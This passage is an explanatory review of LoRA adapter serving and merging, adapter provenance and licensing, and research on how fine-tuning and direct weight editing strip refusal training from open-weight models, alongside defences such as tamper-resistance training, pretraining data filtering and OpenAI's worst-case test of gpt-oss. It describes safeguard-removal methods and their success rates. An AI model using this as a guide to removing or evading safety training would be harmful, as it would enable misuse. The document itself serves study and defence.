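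The server can also process requests for different adapters in the same batch. For request *i*, a layer computes

*h*ᵢ = *Wx*ᵢ + (α/*r*) *B*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

Every request uses the same base weights, so the server multiplies all the inputs by *W* in one operation. It then runs each input through the *A* and *B* of its adapter and adds the result to the output from *W*. The table shows a batch of three requests, where *W* has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the adapters have rank one, and α is 1.

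| Request | Input | Base output | *A* | *B* | Adapter adds | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | none | none | nothing | (2, 3) |

The first and third requests have the same input but get different outputs because only the first uses an adapter.

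For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter adds less than 1% to the number of multiplications. Organising the many small multiplications is harder when requests use different adapters. Servers run them together with specialised GPU programs, and *ALTO* (2026) uses the same approach to train several adapters at once. Merging each adapter into its own copy of the weights would avoid the small multiplications, but requests for different adapters could no longer share the large multiplication by the base weights. A server could instead keep one copy and swap adapters by adding and subtracting their updates, but *S-LoRA* (2023) points out that this is slow when many users want different adapters at the same time.

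*S-LoRA* reports serving thousands of adapters on a single GPU with little overhead. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that ran 25 versions of Mistral-7B on one Nvidia A100, loading each adapter from storage when a request needed it. Adapters for a large base model can still take up a lot of space. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example of 500 adapters of 2 GB each, which take up 1 TB. It also notes that low-rank adapters run more slowly when they share a batch with higher-rank ones.

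Keeping adapters separate also avoids the rounding that merging involves. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), merged and unmerged copies of the same adapters agreed on 92.4% to 99.1% of test answers. A developer who plans to merge an adapter should therefore test the merged model.

### Adding adapters together

Sometimes a developer wants one model with the abilities of several adapters. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) proposes adding together the weight changes from separate fine-tunes:

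*W*_new = *W* + λ(Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂ + …)

For LoRA, each Δ*W* is (α/*r*)*BA*, and λ sets the strength of the combined change. The developer has to multiply each *B* by its own *A* before adding the results. Summing the *A* and *B* matrices separately and then multiplying the sums would also produce terms such as *B*₁*A*₂, which pair one adapter's inputs with another's outputs.

Suppose two rank-one adapters respond to the same input direction, (1, 0). The first adds (0.4, 0.3) to the layer's output and the second adds (0.4, −0.3).

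| | Change to first output number | Change to second output number |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 alone | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Adapter 2 alone | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Both, λ = 1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Both, λ = 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |

The combined change to the first number is twice what either adapter learned. The adapters cancel in the second number, so both lose their effect there. Halving λ corrects the doubling but not the cancellation. If the second adapter responded only to the perpendicular input (0, 1), neither would interfere with the other at this layer. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes nearly perpendicular changes as a critical condition for adding them successfully.

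TIES, another merging method, resolves conflicts entry by entry. It removes the smallest changes, then finds the sign with the greater total magnitude at each entry and averages only the changes with that sign. If two adapters changed an entry by +0.3 and −0.2, adding the changes would give +0.1, while TIES would drop the second adapter's −0.2 and keep +0.3.

### Performance as the number of adapters grows

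Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters (code, mathematics, general language and medicine) into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one after another. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the model solved after each merge.

| Method | No adapters | Code | + Mathematics | + Language | + Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, λ = 1 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| Addition, λ = 0.5 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
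| TIES | 70.7 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 71.9 |

With the adapters at full strength, the score fell with each one added, by 9.2 points in total. Their separate effects can account for the whole drop, since on their own they changed the score by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points, a sum of −10.6. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so there is no sign that the adapters did extra damage by interfering with one another.

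Half-strength addition and TIES appeared to do little harm on GSM8K, but this test favours methods that change the model little. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, so a method that ignored them all would have scored 70.7%. The results show how well a merge preserves an existing ability, not how much of each adapter's skill it keeps. On the HumanEval programming problems, half-strength addition lowered the score from 62.8% to 56.1%, and full-strength addition lowered it to 44.5%.

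Other experiments tested whether the adapters' own knowledge and skills survive merging. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each research paper, then used TIES to merge the adapters for the papers each question was about. Answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even though the right ones were always included. In *HydraOpt* (2025), the best earlier method reduced average performance by 13.2% when merging five adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A server can avoid this loss if it can keep the adapters separate and identify which one each request needs.

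Merging can help when it is unclear which adapter to use. In another experiment, Back and colleagues trained each adapter on part of a document and selected adapters by text similarity. With Qwen3 8B, using the top match gave 39.5% accuracy on QuALITY, while merging the top three gave 46.3%. A single adapter trained on the whole document scored 44.1%.

Public adapters made by strangers are less useful for a new task. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on 62 tasks. They used 100 examples of each task to decide how strongly to apply each adapter. The merged models often beat the base model, but had little advantage over a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When the merge also included the new adapter, replacing the public adapters with random numbers gave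 similar results. Merging did transfer useful skills when the researchers made adapters that were highly relevant to the task.

### Matching an adapter to its base model

An adapter is a correction to particular weights, so it may not work on others. If another model's matrices have different shapes, the software usually reports an error. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for one loads into the other without warning.

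Aharon and colleagues found an adapter whose public page listed it for Llama 3.1 but whose configuration file named Llama 3 as the base model. Adding it to the four merged adapters lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to the base model mismatch, but the adapter's update was also almost three times as large as the mathematics adapter's. Without a test of the same adapter on Llama 3, it isn't clear how much of the drop the mismatch caused. A check on ten short prompts did not reveal the problem, so it is safer to compare the base model named in the configuration file with the exact version in use.

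The researchers also examined 80 adapters from Hugging Face searches for two popular models. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model from the intended one. Many of these may work on the base they name, so the figure shows how often a search returns an unsuitable adapter, not how often publishers mislabel them.

### Licences and lineage

A base model's licence can set conditions for models derived from it, and a developer can't remove those conditions by publishing a derivative under a more permissive licence. An adapter file contains none of the base weights, so the licence's wording may determine whether the file is covered. Anyone who runs the adapter still needs the base model and has to follow its licence.

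The licence listed for a fine-tuned model often doesn't reflect the terms of the model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that licences tended to become more permissive from a model to its derivatives, for example from Meta's Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0, and that some of these changes departed from the original terms. A company choosing a fine-tuned model therefore needs to check the licences of all the models it came from.

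That can mean checking several generations. IBM's Granite 3.1 family had 147 models over five generations, including fine-tunes of fine-tunes and quantised copies. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed such families from tags that name a model's parent, so they could include only the relationships that publishers had recorded. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the document that describes a model and its uses, and half the cards had fewer than about 240 words.

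A model's record may be wrong even if it looks complete. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or incorrect. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four people had to look up facts about models by hand, including whether each model derived from another. If the record doesn't name the base model, comparing the weights of two models with merged adapters can sometimes show whether they share a base.

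## How modification weakens safety training

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even when every training example is harmless. Some people remove refusals on purpose, either by training a model on harmful answers or by editing its weights directly. Editing is possible because refusal in many chat models depends on a small part of their activations, according to research reviewed in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

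Unlike an emergently misaligned model, a model that has merely lost its refusals gives harmful answers only when someone asks for them.

### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured both deliberate and accidental loss of safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the most harmful score before and after fine-tuning.

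| Training examples | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Harmless | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Harmless | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting rates because the two tests used different standing instructions.

The harmful training set had at most 100 examples, while safety training uses thousands or millions. None of the test requests were in the harmful set, so the models had learned to comply in general. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions with helpful replies. A second harmless dataset raised the rates to 12.1% and 23.9%. The damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

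### Results on later models

Deliberate removal of safety training also works on later models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The original Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied much more often than the other original Llama models.

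Guo and colleagues repeated the harmless case on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, using the same 330 requests and a newer model as judge. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Training on harmless examples | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
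| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training damages refusals far more than general ability. The Qwen results after 100 examples support this. But Llama's MMLU score fell by almost 14 points after the same training, and after 5,000 examples it was little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Careful customisation shouldn't do that much damage. The full fine-tuning was probably harsher than most developers would use, so a rate of 75% is more likely a bad case than a typical one.

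With 100 examples, LoRA looks much safer than full fine-tuning, but the adapted models may have kept refusing partly because they had learned little. Adapters learn slowly at first, and these had a lower learning rate, relative to full fine-tuning, than Thinking Machines found best. Guo and colleagues report general benchmarks but not how well each method learned the new data, which a fair comparison would need. With 5,000 examples, the Llama adapter gave harmful answers to nearly half the requests but lost only three points on MMLU, so a developer who checked only MMLU could easily miss the problem.

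Extra safety training before fine-tuning didn't reliably prevent harmful answers afterwards, even when it had eliminated them at first. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on extra safety examples until it gave no harmful answers. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 85.7% in a version trained on 256 of these safety examples and to 59.6% in one trained on about 10,000.

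### The first words of a reply

Xiangyu Qi, who co-led the 2023 study, later proposed a cause with a different group in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves most of what the model knows in place.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is a product:

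*P*(harmful reply) = *P*(harmful opening) × *P*(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.9 and 0.8 before safety training, so their product is 0.72. If safety training reduces the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008 and the model appears safe. If later fine-tuning raises the first factor to 0.5, the product rises to 0.4, even though the model has learned nothing new about the harmful subject.

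Ordinary safety training does little to change the second factor. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, rather than halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation that could receive a low score.

Several experiments support this explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. When Qi, Panda and colleagues started the replies of pretrained models with a short apology and refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma 7B. Those few opening words made models with no safety training look almost as safe as models that had it. Safety-trained models, however, often continued a reply that already began with harmful text, and did so more than half the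 time once the opening was long enough.

The researchers also compared the safety-trained and pretrained models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained models give to each possible next token. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of (0.98, 0.02) and (0.1, 0.9) give a divergence of 2.16, while (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) give only 0.02. On harmful replies, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

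Deliberate fine-tuning also changed the early tokens most. Within a few weight updates, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. To test whether the early tokens were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strongest for the first five tokens. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because protecting the early tokens was enough to prevent most of the increase in harmful answers.

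### What the explanation leaves open

The first words of a response can't be the whole reason fine-tuning weakens safety training. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to refuse even after beginning a harmful response. Its safety training held up better than the original's after harmless fine-tuning, but deliberate fine-tuning could still make it comply with harmful requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard safety training has some effect on later tokens. Presenting the training examples in a different order made that effect about 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens.

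Models' activations also seem to distinguish harmful from harmless text well after the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn at various points in a reply and applied linear probes to the activations there. The activations for harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate as the replies went on. A shallow effect on the output therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped representing harm internally, and shallowness doesn't explain why the model continues the harmful reply anyway.

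Guo and colleagues suggest that training on harmless examples breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing. They applied the logit lens to Llama before and after training. Afterwards, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and went higher. Starting the reply with an apology reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one weakened model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without any change to the weights. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and a model that had forgotten what counts as harmful would probably need more.

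The evidence that the damage is in the last layers is weaker. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the weakened one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But only the final rescaling and the output matrix come after that layer, so the copied vector almost completely determines the next token. The result would therefore be similar wherever the damage was.

They also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. For each matrix, they averaged *gg*ᵀ over 100 examples, where *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and took the largest eigenvalue, which gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After harmless training, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down matrix, while the equivalent measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Some increase is expected, because the gradient is close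 to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusals become less likely. That doesn't explain why the sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so the last layers may still have a special role.

Another theory is that safety weakens because a minority of harmless examples have gradients that conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the examples that conflicted least. These examples weakened safety less than random ones in five of six comparisons, but the rate of harmful answers still exceeded 52% every time. So conflicting gradients make the loss of safety worse, but safety can weaken without them.

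None of these theories predicts how much damage a given harmless dataset will do. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training it on school mathematics raised the rate to only 3.3%. The summarisation task barely affected Gemma. *RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports that LoRA training on similar mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, though less than harmful training did. Developers therefore have to test each customised model.

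### Answering more without knowing more

An altered model answers more requests, but only as well as its knowledge allows. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the two apart by multiplying them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

Accuracy was measured with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless themselves but test knowledge related to harmful tasks. On the biology questions, scores ranged from about 55% for the Llama model with one billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the models' refusals hardly changed these scores.

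| Illustrative model | Compliance | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, original | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Large, altered | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Small, altered | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The product rises because the model complies more often, and it rises further in a larger model because the larger model started with higher accuracy. The product is only a rough index, because guessing alone would give an accuracy of about 0.25, and a model that picks the right option may still fail to answer an open question correctly and completely.

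Removing refusals by fine-tuning can also make a model less useful. Dombrowski and colleagues had another language model rate answers to harmless trivia questions, and the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models. It didn't appear in multiple-choice scores, so a model can keep its knowledge and still write worse answers.

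### Altered models in 2026

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 directly edited models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. Models altered by fine-tuning would add to that figure.

Removing refusals now takes little skill. In a Financial Times test from the same month, journalists removed the guardrails from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times republished the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, but the article doesn't report whether the answers were correct. Google told the Financial Times that this kind of editing was a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

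Some of the other figures come from people with a stake in the subject. The developer of the editing tool used in the test supplied his own counts, and the security company Alice helped the newspaper test altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also comes from a security company. Two research papers, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), give separate counts.

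| Source | Count | Interested party |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News (NPR) | Over 6,000 directly edited models | No |
| Tool developer, in The Irish Times | Over 3,500 models made with his tool, with 13 million downloads | Yes |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies | Yes |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 model repositories | No |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 17,104 candidate models | No |

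The counts overlap and use different definitions, so they shouldn't be added together. The largest comes from searches for terms associated with altered models and may include unaltered ones. 10a Labs used a language model to classify its search results and didn't check the classifications against human judgements. It found that monthly releases of original altered models rose from about 89 before an automated tool appeared in late 2025 to about 338 afterwards. This growth is consistent with NPR's figures, but neither source shows how many people use the models.

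### Legitimate uses and refused harmless requests

People run these models on their own computers, so nobody can observe most of what they do with them. 10a Labs looked for indirect evidence in 1,643 public applications built on altered models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

Security researchers may need a model that will discuss attacks so they can defend against them. In a WXXI News report, Alice's chief executive mentions that use and catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher says police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The tool's developer wants to keep it available and objects to a few companies deciding which questions are acceptable.

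Users of ordinary chatbots also complain that the models refuse harmless requests. The rates of harmful answers in these studies don't measure that problem, since a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The same limitation applies to the models whose refusals Guo and colleagues restored with ten examples. Those models' scores on general benchmarks stayed broadly stable, but the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing ordinary requests.

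## Safeguards against modification and the decision to release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't screen users' requests, watch for misuse or take the model back. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights, and fine-tuning easily removes ordinary safety training. Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable by training models to resist later fine-tuning and by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Developers can also modify a model before release to find out how dangerous other people could make it.

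### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses hazardous knowledge, and then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on data that could restore the unwanted ability.
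2. Measure how much of the ability the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same fine-tuning would recover less.
4. In the same update, penalise any loss of general ability.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ *L*_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after simulated fine-tuning, and E averages over different simulated attacks. *L*_TR is high when the fine-tuned copy has recovered the ability. The two λs set the balance between resistance and general ability. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1 and ran 750 rounds.

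The second loss has two parts, averaged over harmless texts *x*:

*L*_retain = next-token loss + ‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

*h*_θ(*x*) is the residual stream of the model in training, and *h*₀(*x*) is that of the model before tamper-resistance training. The squared distance between them discourages changes to how the model processes ordinary text.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the result of 64 training steps takes a lot of computation. TAR instead uses the approximation that fine-tuning makes the same change to the weights wherever it starts. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1.0, and simulated fine-tuning raises it to 1.4. If the gradient of *L*_TR at 1.4 is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and λ_TR is 4, the update lowers the original weight by 0.2, to 0.8. Under the approximation, the same fine-tuning would then raise it only to 1.2.

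The choice of *L*_TR matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to maximize the attacker's training loss, the loss was high for the first few steps of fine-tuning and then quickly fell. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy in the copy's next-token predictions, and this version eventually held up throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but require expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. They tried up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy, and guessing would score 25%. LLMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

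| Model | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| LLMU, before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| LLMU, after fine-tuning | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR, before fine-tuning | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after fine-tuning | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

LLMU's protection mostly disappeared, while TAR's mostly survived. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points, which is a serious drawback for a developer who wants people to use the model.

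TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 before any fine-tuning.

### How durable the protection is

Averaging results over 26 attacks can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because someone who wants the hidden knowledge needs only one attack to work. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied, particularly against adapter-style fine-tuning.

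Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise. They tested the models that the defences' developers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the defences could resist. Small variations in the test set-up changed the results drastically, and the results sometimes contradicted the claims of durability. They also found that methods meant to remove knowledge often leave it in the model in an easily recoverable form.

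Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks take more effort. They recommend specific claims, like a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. For TAR, that would mean stating which kinds of fine-tuning it resists, and how much, instead of calling the model tamper-resistant in general.

A model that withstood all fine-tuning could still be misused. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation, points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources than training. It argues that resistance to fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete test. The evaluation covers three small models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers built safety into its pretraining.

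### Filtering the pretraining data

TAR is meant to make existing knowledge hard to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, about a twenty-seventh of what Meta reports for Llama 3.1. They trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

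The filter has two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A program looks for terms taken from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, which was about 91% of them.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

Most documents never reached the classifier, so the whole process used less than 1% as much compute as training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

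The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining data and 9.36% of the data for the final phase of training. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only and removed 4.96% of that data. Many of the documents the keywords caught were presumably harmless biology, but the filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks.

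Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model each question without a list of options and compared the probability it assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored near chance on this test.

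The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. They resisted over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering could therefore also protect a developer who customises a model for an innocent purpose.

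O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps isn't many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone able to run it could easily run it for longer. The researchers think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, and mention that WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

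### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

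The model may add little risk if a person can find the same information with an ordinary search. The risk is greater if the model can combine scattered sources or explain material that the person wouldn't understand alone. This test didn't measure either ability.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Earlier studies filtered out toxic and harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training.

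It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to a leading model. The test models were small, had no training as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, after roughly halving the text from several biology datasets used in pretraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a lot from half of the text.

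### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers often report how frequently a new open model refuses harmful requests, but those results don't cover the versions other people will make from it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a modified version could be.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to bring refusals in the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible, once in biology and once in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't release the resulting weights.

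They compared these models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Lower on all but one of OpenAI's tests, about equal on average in an outside organisation's tests | No better on any test |
| Open models | Roughly equal or somewhat better, depending on the test | Not compared |

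OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The trained models still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training barely helped, because the model's main weaknesses were in general skills such as managing its time and using tools. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints.

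Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but didn't substantially advance them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* states that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open models probably did not understate gpt-oss's relative risk, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training and the other models would likely have scored higher with it. The comparison with o3 was less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, gpt-oss fell short of o3, but the two scored about the same in the outside tests. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself and had an interest in releasing the model.

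The results are also only a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the specialised datasets were small, the tools were basic, and more pretraining might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't.

### Why the comparison ages

The released weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but people will be able to modify copies of them with better training methods, data and tools than OpenAI had in 2025. A test before release can't measure the effect of methods that don't exist yet.

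The models used for comparison also go out of date. OpenAI had already treated the closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. Since open models have trailed closed ones by only months on general measures, scoring below o3 would mean little for a model released in late 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

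Comparing each release only with existing open models can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. If every new model scores three points higher than the best one already available, each adds only a little risk, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute risk as well as the increase. If a model crosses an absolute threshold, its developer would need a reason to publish it other than that similar models are already available.

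### The 2026 dispute over open releases

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these questions into a political dispute. The Chinese model performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. It suspected them of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

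On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 organisations a few days later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

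Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, summarises the letter's arguments:

- **Access.** Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without paying to train their own.
- **Competition.** Customers can change suppliers and keep control of their data, so the gains from AI don't go to only a few companies.
- **Safety.** Outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas relying only on closed models creates single points of failure.

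The signatories accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but opposed what they called premature restrictions. They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique but agreed that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

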